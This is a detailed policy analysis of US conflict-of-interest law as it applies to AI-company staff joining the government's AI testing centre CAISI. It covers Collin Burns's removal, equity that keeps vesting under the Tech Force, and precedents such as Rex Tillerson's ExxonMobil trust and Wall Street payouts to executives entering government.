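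A deputy could have handled Anthropic's models in his place. But supervising a deputy's work also counts as taking part, so the deputy would have had to report on those models to someone else, such as the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent institute.

It would have been hard to separate work that affected Anthropic from the rest of the job. CAISI receives about $10 million a year, and its director has to decide which models to test first and how to divide staff and computing power among them. Giving OpenAI's model priority could delay a test of Anthropic's. Even an evaluation of a Chinese model may use Claude for comparison, and an ethics official would have to decide whether Anthropic is a party to that evaluation or is only mentioned in the report.

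Burns could still have done useful work at CAISI, which published assessments of the Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. He could also have used his experience of building frontier models to improve its methods for testing every company's models. It is less clear whether this would justify hiring him as director rather than as a senior scientist, because a scientist can work on other companies' models for a year with little disruption, while a director has to answer for every decision the centre makes.

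An authorisation limited to technical work seems the most defensible compromise. Few people outside Anthropic know how its models are built, so the government would gain a lot from his help designing tests of Mythos and interpreting the results. Someone else could sign the findings and decide what to do about them. It would be much harder to authorise him to negotiate over export controls, because those negotiations affect whether Anthropic can sell its main products and give the negotiator a lot of discretion.

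However, the authorisation would have been at the agency's discretion. A department that distrusted Anthropic could refuse it without finding that Burns had done anything wrong, so a candidate would want to know before resigning whether the department would grant it.

### Distrust of Anthropic

Accounts of Burns's removal describe political distrust. According to the Post, White House officials were concerned that he had worked at a company that had fought bitterly with the administration. MeriTalk, citing the Post, reports that he was removed after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic. The Commerce Department did not publicly give this reason, so it comes only from unnamed sources.

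It is still plausible. If the officials had been worried about his shares, they could have asked him to sell them and stay out of Anthropic matters for a year, though that would have taken longer than four days to arrange. No such arrangement would have satisfied officials who objected to his having worked there at all. Fall had made his career in government and universities, so his appointment avoided that objection.

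The administration's attitude to Anthropic was mixed that week. Trump said on CNBC that "we'll get along with [Anthropic] just fine" and that a deal for military use of its models was possible. Dario Amodei had met the White House chief of staff and the Treasury secretary. But about a week later, Hegseth called Amodei "an ideological lunatic". Burns may have been caught between a department that wanted his expertise and White House officials who still saw his former employer as an opponent.

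The distrust persisted into the summer. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quotes a source familiar with the administration's thinking, who complained in June that Anthropic had not appreciated "the ideological differences" between the two. The White House also raised a security complaint, saying that a foreign entity with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party had gained access to Mythos. A former Anthropic researcher at CAISI could have faced suspicion on both grounds even without owning any shares.

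Selling her shares or recusing herself for a year doesn't show that a researcher agrees with the administration's policy, and ethics law doesn't require her to agree. An administration that does require agreement excludes people whom the conflict rules would admit. If it excludes them after they have resigned from their companies, they lose the government post as well as whatever they gave up to meet those rules.

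### CAISI after Burns

Fall took over in late April and resigned on 20 July. The administration didn't say why, and no report connects his departure with shares. If Burns had also stayed for about three months, the one-year restriction on Anthropic matters would have covered his entire term. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, became acting director of CAISI while keeping his NIST post.

By then the White House was already closely involved in running the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that in around April, Lutnick invited two White House officials to manage it jointly: Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities, and did not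 list CAISI as a participant.

In October 2026, after the centre had become CAISSI, the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. On 8 November, Associated Press (AP) reported that the centre still had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told AP that the administration had recently asked staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that the White House might alter or suppress test results to please the industry, while others thought closer ties could bring the centre more influence and money.

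The centre's budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Replacing the shares that the researcher in the example would forfeit, worth $2,490,000 at the listing price, would use about a quarter of the centre's annual budget.

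## The US Tech Force: shares that keep vesting during government service

Collin Burns reportedly gave up Anthropic equity to join the government. The US Tech Force, a federal recruitment programme that began four months before his appointment, lets some people avoid that loss. They take unpaid leave from their companies and work for a federal agency for one to two years while their shares keep vesting.

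Continued vesting raised a question under 18 U.S.C. § 209, the criminal statute that bars outside pay for government work. In March 2026 the Justice Department advised that the arrangement is generally lawful, on the assumption that employees stay out of any matter affecting their own company. An engineer rebuilding a benefits website can easily do that, but a researcher on leave from an AI company could hardly stay out of such matters at CAISI, which exists largely to test the models of a few such companies.

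### The programme and its partner companies

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, announced the Tech Force on 15 December 2025. The Institute for Law & AI's *US Tech Force* describes a plan to hire about 1,000 technologists a year, most early in their careers. Their main task is to modernise the government's ageing computer systems and speed up its use of AI. Evaluating frontier models isn't on the list of projects, although the Institute argues that it would suit the programme and help attract good candidates. OPM named the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, among the participating departments.

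The first partner companies included OpenAI, xAI, Meta and Google Public Sector. By June 2026 there were 37, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Expands Tech Force With 9 New Industry Partners*. Anthropic is not among them.

The companies provide training and nominate some of their own staff, chiefly experienced engineering managers who lead teams of younger recruits. Nominees can resign or take unpaid leave. A manager at OpenAI may have many unvested shares to protect, unlike a recruit fresh from university, who has none. An OPM spokesperson quoted in Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* expected the Justice Department's advice to matter mainly for the 100 or more managers OPM hoped to recruit from partner companies.

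### What § 209 prohibits

Besides the limits § 208 places on the matters an official can work on, § 209 restricts who can pay her for the work. An officer or employee of the executive branch commits an offence if she receives salary, or a contribution or supplement to it, from a source other than the United States as compensation for government services. Both she and the payer risk a fine and imprisonment. Special government employees are exempt, including David Sacks, who made AI policy under a waiver.

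Anthropic would plainly violate § 209 if it topped up a researcher's government salary while she worked at CAISI. If it paid her final month's wages at the company after she had started at CAISI, § 209 would not apply, because the payment would be for company work. An RSU that vests during government service is harder to classify, because Anthropic promised it before she joined the government but she receives it only if she remains an Anthropic employee.

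OPM accepted that such vesting met the first three elements, so the only open question was whether the shares were compensation for government services. The Office of Legal Counsel told OPM on 4 February 2026 that they generally were not, and explained its reasons in an opinion on 3 March.

### Company A and the "intentional, direct link"

Leave and pay policies differ between companies, so OPM asked the lawyers to consider a hypothetical company based on OPM's conversations with several firms. Company A is a large, listed technology company with a diversified business and several federal contracts, including one with the agency that its employee will join. In December 2024, before any discussion of the Tech Force, it granted the employee RSUs on its standard terms. They vest in equal quarterly instalments over three years, and the only condition is that he stays employed. In January 2026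 he starts a 12-month government job while on unpaid leave. Company A nominated him for the programme but did not choose the agency.

By then, four of the twelve instalments have vested. Four more vest during the year, so he receives a third of the grant while he is a federal employee.

The Office of Legal Counsel reads § 209 as requiring an "intentional, direct link" between the outside pay and the government service. A looser connection is not enough. The employee may have accepted the job only because his shares would keep vesting, but the test is mainly about the company's purpose in paying him. The lawyers look for evidence of that purpose by asking six questions:

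1. Do the agency and the company have a substantial relationship or pattern of dealings?
2. Can the employee influence the government on the company's behalf?
3. Has the company expressed an intention to pay for government service?
4. Do the circumstances suggest that the company had some other motive?
5. Would the company make the same payments to people who do not work for the government?
6. Does the company distribute the payments on a basis unrelated to government service?

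The list is not exhaustive, and the lawyers weigh the answers together.

Company A is one of the agency's contractors. This could be a problem if the contract took up a substantial part of a small agency's funds or provided much of Company A's revenue. Neither seemed likely for a large, diversified company.

The employee also has little power to help Company A. He works on separate technical projects at grade GS-14, the second-highest on the main federal pay scale, and does not make policy. He recuses himself from matters that affect the company. The lawyers thought that recusal largely removes the concern about influence and makes the contracts matter much less. They suggested that a company with unusually close ties to an agency not grant leave to work there, as a precaution rather than a legal duty.

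OPM promised that partner companies would expressly deny intending to pay for government service. The lawyers counted this in the arrangement's favour but gave it little weight, because a company is unlikely to admit such an intention.

The basis for distributing the shares was also unrelated to government service. Company A fixed the amounts and dates in December 2024, so the employee gets the same shares on the same dates whether he spends 2026 working at the company, on parental leave or at a federal agency.

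The question about other motives is a catch-all. The lawyers thought Company A's RSUs were meant to reward past work and keep staff for the long term, and that the company would benefit from having the employee back. They drew on their office's 1976 advice about White House Fellows, who spend a year in government. Under that advice, an employer could count the year as service when calculating a fellow's future holiday entitlement, but could not ordinarily grant several weeks of paid holiday as if the fellow had earned it during that year. The lawyers treated continued vesting as permitted too, but admitted that it was a closer question than counting the year towards future holiday.

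Their description of the units as already "earned" is doubtful. If the employee resigned in January 2026, he would lose the eight remaining instalments, whereas a company normally can't withhold earned wages when someone resigns. Accounting rules also spread the cost of such grants over the years of work the grants require, which is why Anthropic went public with $26.8 billion in employee stock costs still unrecognised.

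The conclusion doesn't depend on that description, though. The shares could instead be a reward for staying with Company A and coming back, and § 209 prohibits pay for government work, not pay for loyalty to a private employer. But this reading makes the § 208 problem look worse, because an official whose company pays him to stay loyal has an obvious reason to favour it.

### General leave and civic leave

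Company A's leave policy determines whether it treats government staff like other employees, and OPM described two versions of that policy. Under the general-leave version, employees can take medical, parental, administrative or personal leave, and Company A has routinely used its discretion to approve other absences.

Company A has also adopted a civic-leave policy for staff who take government or other public-service roles. The leave is unpaid and open to people with at least two years at the company and a strong performance record. RSUs keep vesting, and health insurance continues for up to 13 months. Contributions to the pension plan and the share purchase plan stop until the employee returns.

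The Office of Legal Counsel saw no contradiction between the company designing a policy to support public service and denying that it was paying for government work. In 2022 the Office had accepted a similar explanation from Stanford University, which let a professor keep a subsidised mortgage while on leave to work for the government. Stanford had said it wanted to let staff serve the public good, and it had also granted extended leave to people who taught in high schools or helped start-ups.

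Company A's record matters more than the name of its policy. Allowing leave only for federal jobs would suggest that the company was paying for government service. A new policy that also covers other kinds of work is better evidence of an innocent purpose, even if nobody has used it yet. A record of granting leave for other public-interest work is at least as good, and perhaps better.

Leave for illness or a new baby counts for less, partly because the law often requires companies to grant it. A company that grants leave only for personal reasons or government service seems to prefer government service to other jobs. The lawyers still thought personal leave was relevant because it shows that the company doesn't reserve the benefit for officials.

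They therefore told OPM that Company A would not need a civic-leave policy if it had a general leave policy and an established practice of granting leave for other professional work. A civic-leave policy would matter more if staff had used general leave only for personal reasons. In either case, employees on leave to serve in government must not get better terms than colleagues on comparable leave. The 13 months of health insurance could be a problem if an employee who took leave to work for a charity did not receive it.

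AI companies are young and may have few precedents. A company that wanted to let staff join CAISI would be in a stronger position if it had already approved leave with continued vesting for work at a university or nonprofit. The researcher in the earlier example, who has been at her company for 18 months, would be too new for Company A's civic leave and would have to ask for discretionary leave.

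### Share grants close to a nomination

Company A may choose whether to grant leave because the vesting schedule then applies automatically. Discretion over the shares themselves is riskier. The Office of Legal Counsel has declined to approve discretionary grants of stock options, or separation payments, from former employers. If a company decides to give someone shares when it knows she is entering government, it is easier to infer that the company is paying her for going.

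Suppose the researcher's company gave her an extra 10,000 RSUs, worth $830,000 at Anthropic's listing price of $83, a few weeks after nominating her for the Tech Force. The lawyers would not say how they would treat such a purely discretionary grant. A grant shortly before the nomination would raise similar doubts, because the company would presumably have already chosen her.

They advised OPM to make sure that partner companies complete any discretionary grants before they start deciding whom to nominate. A company that is already considering a researcher for nomination when it awards them shares would not meet this standard, even if it makes the nomination later.

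New grants during the leave are also risky. The lawyers said such grants could in some circumstances create the prohibited link, although a grant made only for past work, without regard to the employee's government job, would in theory be acceptable. A cautious company would probably exclude staff on government leave from its next round of grants. At a company that makes large grants every year, the researcher would then return with fewer unvested units than colleagues who stayed.

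### Limits of the opinion

The Office of Legal Counsel concluded only that continued vesting does not violate § 209 "as a facial matter", meaning on the facts OPM described. Judging an individual case would require examining the company's policies and the employee's grant. The office also did not decide whether these awards could qualify for § 209's separate exception for certain benefit plans maintained by a former employer, including stock bonus plans.

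The advice covers technical staff at a large listed company. The lawyers did not consider the more complicated packages that executives receive, because OPM expected to recruit mainly young people on standard terms. They also left out start-ups, which have fewer settled policies and which they understood to use RSUs more to save cash than to keep staff. The advice would also not cover a CAISI director on leave from a company, because the lawyers relied on the recruits having no policymaking role.

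Anthropic was a poor match for Company A when the opinion came out. It was not yet listed, and most of its RSUs depended on both continued service and its registration for the listing, whereas Company A's depended only on employment. Since Anthropic listed in November 2026, only the service condition remains. Its options are less of a problem, because the lawyers saw no material difference between RSUs and certain options that vest purely with time. But Anthropic's business is still much less diversified than Company A's. OpenAI is a Tech Force partner, but was still unlisted in November.

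The reasoning is not limited to the Tech Force or to technology companies. The lawyers said it could apply to others in a similar position, so an Anthropic employee might use it even though Anthropic isn't a partner. Courts can disagree with the opinion, and a later administration could withdraw it, but prosecutors would struggle to charge someone who had followed it in good faith.

### A year's leave with 48,000 units

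If the researcher with 48,000 RSUs resigns after 18 months, she forfeits 30,000 units, worth $2,490,000 at the listing price. If she takes a year's unpaid leave instead, 12,000 more units vest while she is away, worth $996,000 at the same price, or about five times a government salary of $200,000. She returns with 30,000 vested shares and 18,000 units still to vest.

Continued vesting therefore removes the immediate loss, but it gives her a strong reason to return to the company. If she decided after the year to stay in government permanently, she would have to resign from the company and forfeit the remaining 18,000 units, worth $1,494,000. After a two-year leave, she would forfeit 6,000 units, worth $498,000. This incentive to return may be an advantage for the Tech Force, because OPM wants people to move in and out of government. But an oversight body that needs experienced staff for longer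 would keep losing them just as they had learned the job.

Her stake in the company is also larger than if she had resigned. The Office of Government Ethics' *Conflicts of Interest Considerations*, guidance last updated in August 2024, treats RSUs as a potential conflict from the day an employee receives them, vested or not. Units she forfeits stop being a conflict. On the first day of her leave, a 10% fall in the $83 share price would reduce the value of her 48,000 shares and units by $398,400. If she had resigned and kept only her 18,000 vested shares, the same fall would reduce their value by $149,400.

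The securities exemption that lets officials keep small holdings in listed companies does not cover RSUs either, however few are left to vest.

### The same leave at CAISI

Suppose Anthropic grants her a year's leave to work at CAISI. She has conflicts of interest from her vested shares, her unvested units and her employment at Anthropic. Because she is still an Anthropic employee, § 208 treats the company's financial interests as hers. The Office of Government Ethics notes that this applies even if her position at Anthropic is unpaid.

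| Source of the conflict | If she sells her vested shares | If she gives up her unvested units | If she resigns from Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18,000 vested shares | Ends | Remains | Remains until she sells them |
| 30,000 unvested units | Remains | Ends | Ends, because she forfeits them |
| Employment at Anthropic | Remains | Remains | Ends, though the one-year rule on former employers then applies |

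Her shares keep vesting only while she stays employed by the company, and that employment is itself a conflict of interest. She can end the conflict only by resigning, which would also end the vesting, so no arrangement that deals only with her shares can solve the problem.

Recusal would leave her very little to do. Like a director who still held Anthropic shares, she could not test Claude or help write a standard for the frontier companies, and she would need an ethics official's advice before testing a rival's model. *Current Government Employees*, an archived federal ethics page, describes § 208 as covering virtually any assignment an employee might receive. She could probably work on the centre's computer systems, or on statistical methods that apply to all kinds of software, but CAISI wouldn't need someone from Anthropic for that.

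Burns had resigned from Anthropic, so once he had sold any remaining shares, the main restriction on him would have been the one-year rule on former employers. For someone on leave, that year begins only when she leaves the company for good.

A waiver under § 208 could allow her to test Claude, but it would weaken her position under § 209. The Office of Legal Counsel approved continued vesting on the assumption that employees would be recused from any matter affecting their company. With a waiver, she could influence a decision about Anthropic while receiving shares from it. CAISI is also small, and dealing with the frontier developers is central to its work, so the first two of the six questions would count against her. The answers to the other four might still make the vesting lawful, but she could not rely on this opinion to establish that.

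Even with recusal, an Anthropic employee serving at CAISI could learn about the weaknesses of a rival's unreleased model and then return to the company. The Partnership for Public Service's *Trading Places Appendix 2* (2021) describes a Defense Department exchange that bars company staff from nonpublic information of business value. CAISI could adopt the same rule, but it would block much of the information its testers need. Without such a rule, OpenAI might reasonably refuse to show an unreleased model to a centre where an Anthropic employee worked.

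Recruiting from a company further from the AI frontier would cause fewer problems. An engineering manager on leave from Workday, which makes personnel and accounting software, could probably test Claude without much effect on Workday's finances. But she would be less likely to know how a frontier model is trained, and that knowledge was the reason for recruiting from an AI company. The Tech Force's early-career recruits may suit CAISI better than its managers, because many will have no current employer whose interests could count as theirs.

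### The critics and OPM's defence

Richard Painter, a White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, told Nextgov/FCW that recusal might work in some jobs, but he was sceptical without knowing what the recruits would do. His main concern was § 208, which the Justice Department had largely assumed would not be a problem. He said that in the Bush administration it would have been a "no-go" for someone with AI stock to give advice on AI.

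His objection applies well beyond CAISI, because the Tech Force's main purpose is to bring AI into government. An OpenAI manager who replaces an old payroll database can leave the choice of AI tools to a colleague, but one who leads an agency's adoption of AI cannot avoid decisions that could win OpenAI a contract or give it to a rival. OPM can limit the problem by placing each manager carefully, and the Justice Department's condition gives it a reason to do so.

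Nearly 20,000 federal IT workers had left under the Trump administration by June 2026, and the net loss after new hires was about 16,700, according to Federal News Network's *Trump administration builds on Tech Force model to recruit IT workers* (2026). Cynthia Brown, senior ethics counsel at the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW), asked why the government was replacing its own technologists with people who might still be beholden to a company. She argued that if the government wanted outsiders, they should leave their companies first.

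Michael Fallings, a managing partner at a law firm, asked whether someone with two employers would be more loyal to the company or to the government. He also expected ethical problems that nobody could foresee until the employees were in place. Recusal only partly addresses the question of loyalty, because a manager on leave depends on her company for her next promotion and share grant, and this could influence her outlook even when no specific matter affects the company.

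OPM's director, Kupor (2026), defended the arrangement in *Pounding the Rock at OPM* the week before these criticisms appeared. He argued that nearly everyone the government would want from the private sector has substantial deferred pay, that forfeiting it would be "unworkable", and that restructuring it would be complex. For example, a company could cancel the unvested shares and pay roughly their value in cash into an independently managed trust, as ExxonMobil did when Rex Tillerson became Secretary of State, but that would need its own legal review. Kupor also argued that people should not have to choose between a career in government and one in business.

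Following Brown's advice would be very expensive for someone like the researcher, as he says, but "unworkable" is too strong as a general claim. Defense One (2026) reports that Hernandez-Baquero, a Raytheon executive nominated to a government post, agreed in April to forfeit his unvested stock units once confirmed. He had been at Raytheon since 2021 and was probably giving up less than an early employee of an AI company would, and a senior appointment offers rewards that a technical post doesn't. His case shows that some people will accept forfeiture for the right job, but it is weak evidence of what mid-level engineers would do.

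Fallings's worry about loyalty also applies to people who have resigned. OPM's *Making Government Cool Again* promises early-career recruits an exclusive recruiting fair with the partner companies at the end of their two years. A recruit who hopes for a job at OpenAI may be reluctant to offend it, and § 208 covers a future employer only once the recruit is negotiating or has an arrangement with it. Employees on leave have a stronger tie to their company, but an ethics office at least knows about it.

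Letting a recruit keep her unvested shares lowers the financial cost of joining the government, which was Kupor's concern, but it does not answer Painter's objection, because it makes her no more suitable to judge her own company. For most Tech Force projects, OPM can let her keep the shares and still address that objection by sending her to an agency where her company's interests rarely arise. CAISI cannot do this if it wants someone from a frontier developer.

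The arrangement also relies on ethics officials noticing when a job changes. For example, in August 2026, CREW's *Request for investigation of OPM Director Scott Kupor's financial conflicts of interest* (2026) asked OPM's inspector general to examine Kupor's shares in Robinhood, a trading platform and Tech Force partner. In June he had reported selling Robinhood stock worth $1.7 million to $3.5 million. An OPM spokesperson said the ethics review at his confirmation had not required him to sell because OPM had no financial relationship with the company.

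CREW's complaint is an allegation, and a breach of § 208 may be hard to show because Kupor's work on the Tech Force would need to have had a direct and predictable effect on Robinhood's finances. But he signed his ethics agreement in April 2025, eight months before the Tech Force began, so it could not have dealt with the partnership specifically. A manager's ethics agreement could have the same gap if her agency decides halfway through her leave to buy an AI system.

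### Placements so far

The first manager on unpaid leave was due to start at OPM in early June 2026, according to FedScoop's *Tech Force director says roughly 200 have been hired through the program*. Kevin Hennecken, who runs the Tech Force, said at least 15 more people were being considered for management posts. He wouldn't name the first manager's company, and OPM had not named it by 8 June, according to FedScoop's *Cisco, Scale AI among new batch of Tech Force partners*. By mid-June the manager had started work and the programme had about 60 people in post in total, according to FedScoop's *OPM wants to leverage talent exchanges that would place feds in industry*.

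FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports that about 500 people were at work in mid-November, half the goal for the first group. Kupor did not say how many were managers on leave from their companies, and OPM has not published a count of people whose shares are still vesting. The article does not mention any of these managers working at CAISI.

The figure of 500 doesn't show whether continued vesting attracts people who would otherwise have refused to join, because the programme recruits mainly people at the start of their careers, who have few or no unvested shares. The number of managers would be more informative, but a low number would be hard to interpret because slow onboarding, which federal officials have blamed for the programme's delays, would hold up managers whether or not they could keep their shares.

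## Rex Tillerson and Wall Street: unvested shares paid out on entering government

Continued vesting protects a researcher's shares only while she works for her company, which is itself a conflict of interest. Accelerated vesting would let her resign, because the company gives her the unvested shares, or cash in their place, when she leaves. ExxonMobil and several Wall Street banks made such arrangements years before AI researchers had comparable sums at stake.

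### ExxonMobil's cash trust

Rex Tillerson retired as ExxonMobil's chairman and chief executive on 31 December 2016, after Donald Trump chose him as Secretary of State. He still held 2,026,000 restricted shares and restricted stock units, which he would have received over the next ten years. Toh (2017), in *Exxon Agrees to Cut Ties with Trump’s Secretary of State Pick*, valued them at about $182 million on 3 January 2017, the day Tillerson and the company agreed to replace them.

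Under ExxonMobil's *Cancellation and Exchange Agreement* (2017), Tillerson surrendered all these awards, and the company paid cash into an irrevocable trust at Northern Trust, a bank. The sum was the value of the shares minus 1.6%. The agreement based that value on the average share price over ten trading days shortly before the payment, so one unusual day would make little difference.

ExxonMobil's *Form 8-K* (2017), a notice to investors, put the discount at about $3 million. Tillerson (2017), in *Ethics Undertakings*, his letter to the State Department, explained that the discount made up for ExxonMobil paying the money into the trust years early and waiving its right to cancel awards if, for example, a former executive harmed the company. The awards already paid him dividends, so he had lost little by waiting for the shares, which helps explain why the discount was only 1.6% on payments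 spread over ten years. He also gave up bonus units worth about $3.9 million without compensation, which left him about $7 million worse off overall.

The trust pays Tillerson on the original ten-year schedule. While he was in office, it could hold only cash and cash equivalents, US government debt, municipal bonds and certain diversified funds. If he takes a job in the oil and gas industry before the last payment, he loses whatever remains, and the trustee gives it to charities that fight poverty or disease in developing countries. Neither he nor ExxonMobil can choose the charities. When Trump dismissed him in March 2018, Fortune (2018) reported that he could forfeit roughly $180 million by joining a competitor.

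Under the arrangement, Tillerson could also postpone a tax bill that Gandel (2017), in *How Exxon and Trump Are Helping Rex Tillerson*, put at $71 million. That is about what he would owe on $180 million at 39.6%, the top federal income tax rate at the time.

### What the trust changed

Before the exchange, a 10% fall in ExxonMobil's share price would have cut the value of Tillerson's awards by about $18 million. Afterwards, the same fall would have affected the trust only through any small ExxonMobil holding in a diversified fund. He also no longer needed the company to stay solvent for ten years, because the cash was already outside its control.

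Waiving the right to cancel the payout was just as important. If ExxonMobil had kept that right, it could have threatened the Secretary of State's payout by claiming that his decisions had harmed its business.

Tillerson also owned more than 600,000 shares outright, according to ExxonMobil. These were not part of the trust, and he promised to sell them within 90 days of his confirmation. Until the company paid out his pension, he had to stay out of matters that could affect its ability or willingness to pay. The one-year rule on former employers also kept him out of matters in which ExxonMobil was a party.

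Public Citizen's *Does Tillerson’s Deal With Exxon Eliminate His Interest in the Company?* pointed out that one document said Tillerson would lose the money if he returned to the industry, while another referred to "competitive" employment. If that word exempted ExxonMobil, it would be the only oil company he could join without losing the money, which would give him a reason to favour it in office. The trust deed's definition makes this reading unlikely because it covers every member of the American Petroleum Institute, a trade group that includes ExxonMobil. However, the deed leaves the decision entirely to the trustee.

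Tillerson would not have lost his unvested shares by retiring. ExxonMobil's plan allowed its compensation committee to let people keep their awards if they left at 55 or older with at least 15 years' service, and the committee usually did so. The trust therefore replaced shares he was already going to receive. By contrast, a researcher who leaves Anthropic after 18 months would normally forfeit her unvested units, so paying her for them would be a new benefit.

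### Antonio Weiss and Lazard

Several banks did offer that kind of benefit. In November 2014, President Obama nominated Antonio Weiss, the head of investment banking at Lazard, to be the Treasury's Under Secretary for Domestic Finance. POGO's *Treasury Nominee Eligible for “Revolving Door” Rewards*, an analysis by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, describes what his retirement agreement could release early:

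- restricted stock worth $1 million to $5 million, which normally required him to stay through 2017
- RSUs worth $5 million to $25 million, on the same condition
- interests in Lazard's investment portfolios worth about $3.1 million, due in March 2015 and March 2016

These total between $9.1 million and $33.1 million. The range is wide because federal disclosure forms let officials report many assets in broad bands.

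Weiss told the Treasury that Lazard would release the awards after he resigned and before he took office, or he would forfeit them. The timing mattered because § 209, which bans outside pay for government work, applies to people who are already federal employees.

Fortune's *U.S. Treasury nominee Weiss withdraws from consideration* (2015) reports that Weiss withdrew from consideration for that post in January 2015, after Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that Obama kept choosing people with close Wall Street ties for senior economic jobs. Like the White House's distrust of Collin Burns, Warren's objection concerned where the nominee had worked, so no arrangement for his shares would have answered it.

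Lazard was one of several Wall Street firms that made it financially attractive for executives to take government jobs. POGO had reported a year earlier that Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Citigroup did so too. David Yermack, a finance professor at New York University, told POGO that companies don't want to keep paying people who join a competitor, but don't regard the government as one. He added that contacts in government are useful, and that people who move in and out of government with changes of administration would be harder to recruit if they lost their pay each time.

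### The shareholder proposals

The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, challenged these clauses as a shareholder in late 2014, writing to the banks to ask why they paid senior people to leave. Heather Slavkin Corzo, an AFL-CIO official, argued that a company loses valuable skills when such people leave, so shareholders gain nothing from making it easier, unless the payment is a "backdoor way to pay off" a new official.

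The federation first asked Citigroup for a report on the shares that vest when senior executives resign to enter government, in a proposal that Truthout quotes. Fortune (2014) describes plans for similar proposals at Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan and Morgan Stanley. Citigroup, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley tried to keep the proposal off their ballots, but the Securities and Exchange Commission refused to let them.

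In November 2015 the AFL-CIO went further and asked six banks, including Lazard, to ban the payments. Morgan Stanley's board opposed the ban, which won only 16% of the votes cast, according to Fox Business' *Union Pushes Morgan Stanley to Bar Payouts For U.S. Gov't-Job Takers*. The federation tried again the next year, after the payout to Gary Cohn, Goldman's former president, drew attention to the practice. Proxy Preview's *Other Political Activity Issues* shows that the proposal was in its fourth year at Citigroup and JPMorgan.

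Lazard's board replied that the firm "fosters a strong culture of public service", according to an opponent of the clauses writing in Truthout. Even if true, this doesn't explain why shareholders should pay for it. ExxonMobil gave a fuller defence in Tillerson's agreement, arguing that executives entering government should not keep a financial interest in the company, because that would create a conflict, or have to forfeit a large part of the pay they had received for past work, because that would deter them from serving.

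### Does the payment buy goodwill?

Sheila Bair, a former chair of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, said that only Wall Street logic could make such a payment look like "anything other than a bribe". She would rather people who needed the money stayed out of government.

The usual defense of these payouts is that a payment fixed in advance leaves the official nothing to gain from later decisions. Once ExxonMobil had paid cash into Tillerson's trust, no decision that helped the company could have increased that payment. This defense fits Weiss less well because Lazard's agreement provided for the early release of shares and fund interests. The value of any Lazard shares he received would still have depended on the firm's performance until he sold them.

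Even a cash payment removes only the incentive created by the shares. Someone who has just received $20 million from a bank may still feel grateful to it, and § 208 does not cover that because gratitude is not a financial interest. She may also hope to return to the bank. The ban on working in the oil industry made a return expensive for Tillerson, but POGO mentions no such condition in Weiss's agreement.

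If a company can choose whether to pay out unvested shares, it can pay people who are likely to be friendly in office and refuse its critics. A contractual right to the shares removes that choice. But if the contract releases shares only to people entering government, while a colleague who leaves to teach forfeits hers, people can reasonably ask what the company expects in return.

### The two-year rule on payments from former employers

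US ethics regulations address the goodwill problem in 5 C.F.R. § 2635.503. It used to refer to "extraordinary payments" from former employers, and the current text in the eCFR, the government's online collection of regulations, calls them "covered payments". A payment is covered if it meets three conditions:

- It is worth more than $10,000, in cash or in another form such as shares.
- The employer decided on it after learning that the person was a candidate for a government job or had accepted one.
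- It does not come from a qualifying programme.

For two years from the date of payment, anyone who receives a covered payment must stay out of matters in which the former employer is a party. An official who received one a month before taking office would have 23 months of recusal left. As with the one-year rule, she could still work on general standards that involve no specific party. The head of the agency can waive the recusal only after finding that the payment was too small to make a reasonable person question the official's impartiality, which would be hard to conclude about a $2 million payment.

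A qualifying programme can be a written plan that treats people entering government no better than others. An unwritten practice also qualifies if the company has made similar payments to people who were not entering government.

The rule did not previously cover written plans that favoured future officials. In *Modernization Updates to Standards of Ethical Conduct* (2024), the Office of Government Ethics said it had seen more of these plans than it expected, including ones that accelerated vesting, and had changed the definition so that the rule would cover them. The change took effect in August 2024. One federal agency warned that it could delay people from entering government, but the Office saw no sign of that.

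The Wall Street clauses would probably now lead to two years of recusal. This is open to some argument if a contract signed years earlier makes the payment automatic, because the company then makes no decision after learning about the government job. But the Office's explanation suggests it meant to cover such clauses anyway.

The rule does not apply when a company pays out early an interest that has already vested, since that changes only the timing. Tillerson's letter promised one year of recusal from ExxonMobil matters and did not mention a two-year recusal. Ethics officials presumably accepted that the trust replaced awards he was entitled to keep.

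### The 2002 memorandum

Even if an official recuses under § 2635.503, the payment must still be lawful under § 209. In December 2002, Edward Whelan of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, advising the White House counsel, approved a company's agreement to accelerate stock for a federal employee.

The Office of Legal Counsel recounted his reasoning in its 2026 opinion on the Tech Force. The company had made similar agreements with former employees who needed to comply with accounting rules or divide property in a divorce. Although it might never have done so for someone whose new private employer required divestment, these agreements suggested that it wanted to help former staff meet any legal requirements they faced, rather than pay them for government work.

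The memorandum helps a company with a record of accelerating the vesting of shares for other reasons. It offers much less support for a one-off payment to a researcher joining CAISI, because the Office is cautious about discretionary payments.

### What it would cost an AI company

The reports discussed earlier on Anthropic's and OpenAI's share grants mention no clause that releases shares to staff entering government. Employees' contracts could still contain one, since news coverage rarely describes such terms. Burns reportedly gave up Anthropic equity, which is weak evidence that the company had no such general clause in April 2026.

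The table applies the options to the researcher who leaves Anthropic after 18 months with 18,000 vested shares and 30,000 unvested units, at the listing price of $83. The last column assumes that she sells all her shares and that any payment is a covered one.

| Arrangement | Value she receives for the 30,000 units | Anthropic shares she owns on leaving | Recusal from Anthropic matters |
|---|---|---|---|
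| Forfeiture | $0 | 18,000 | One year from leaving |
| Early release of the shares | $2,490,000 | 48,000 | Two years from payment |
| Cash trust with ExxonMobil's 1.6% discount | $2,450,160 | 18,000 | Two years from payment |

Releasing the shares would require little cash from Anthropic, but until she sold them she would have a stake worth $3,984,000. The trust would not enlarge her stake. If it followed her vesting schedule, it would pay her $81,672 a month for 30 months, before any investment income.

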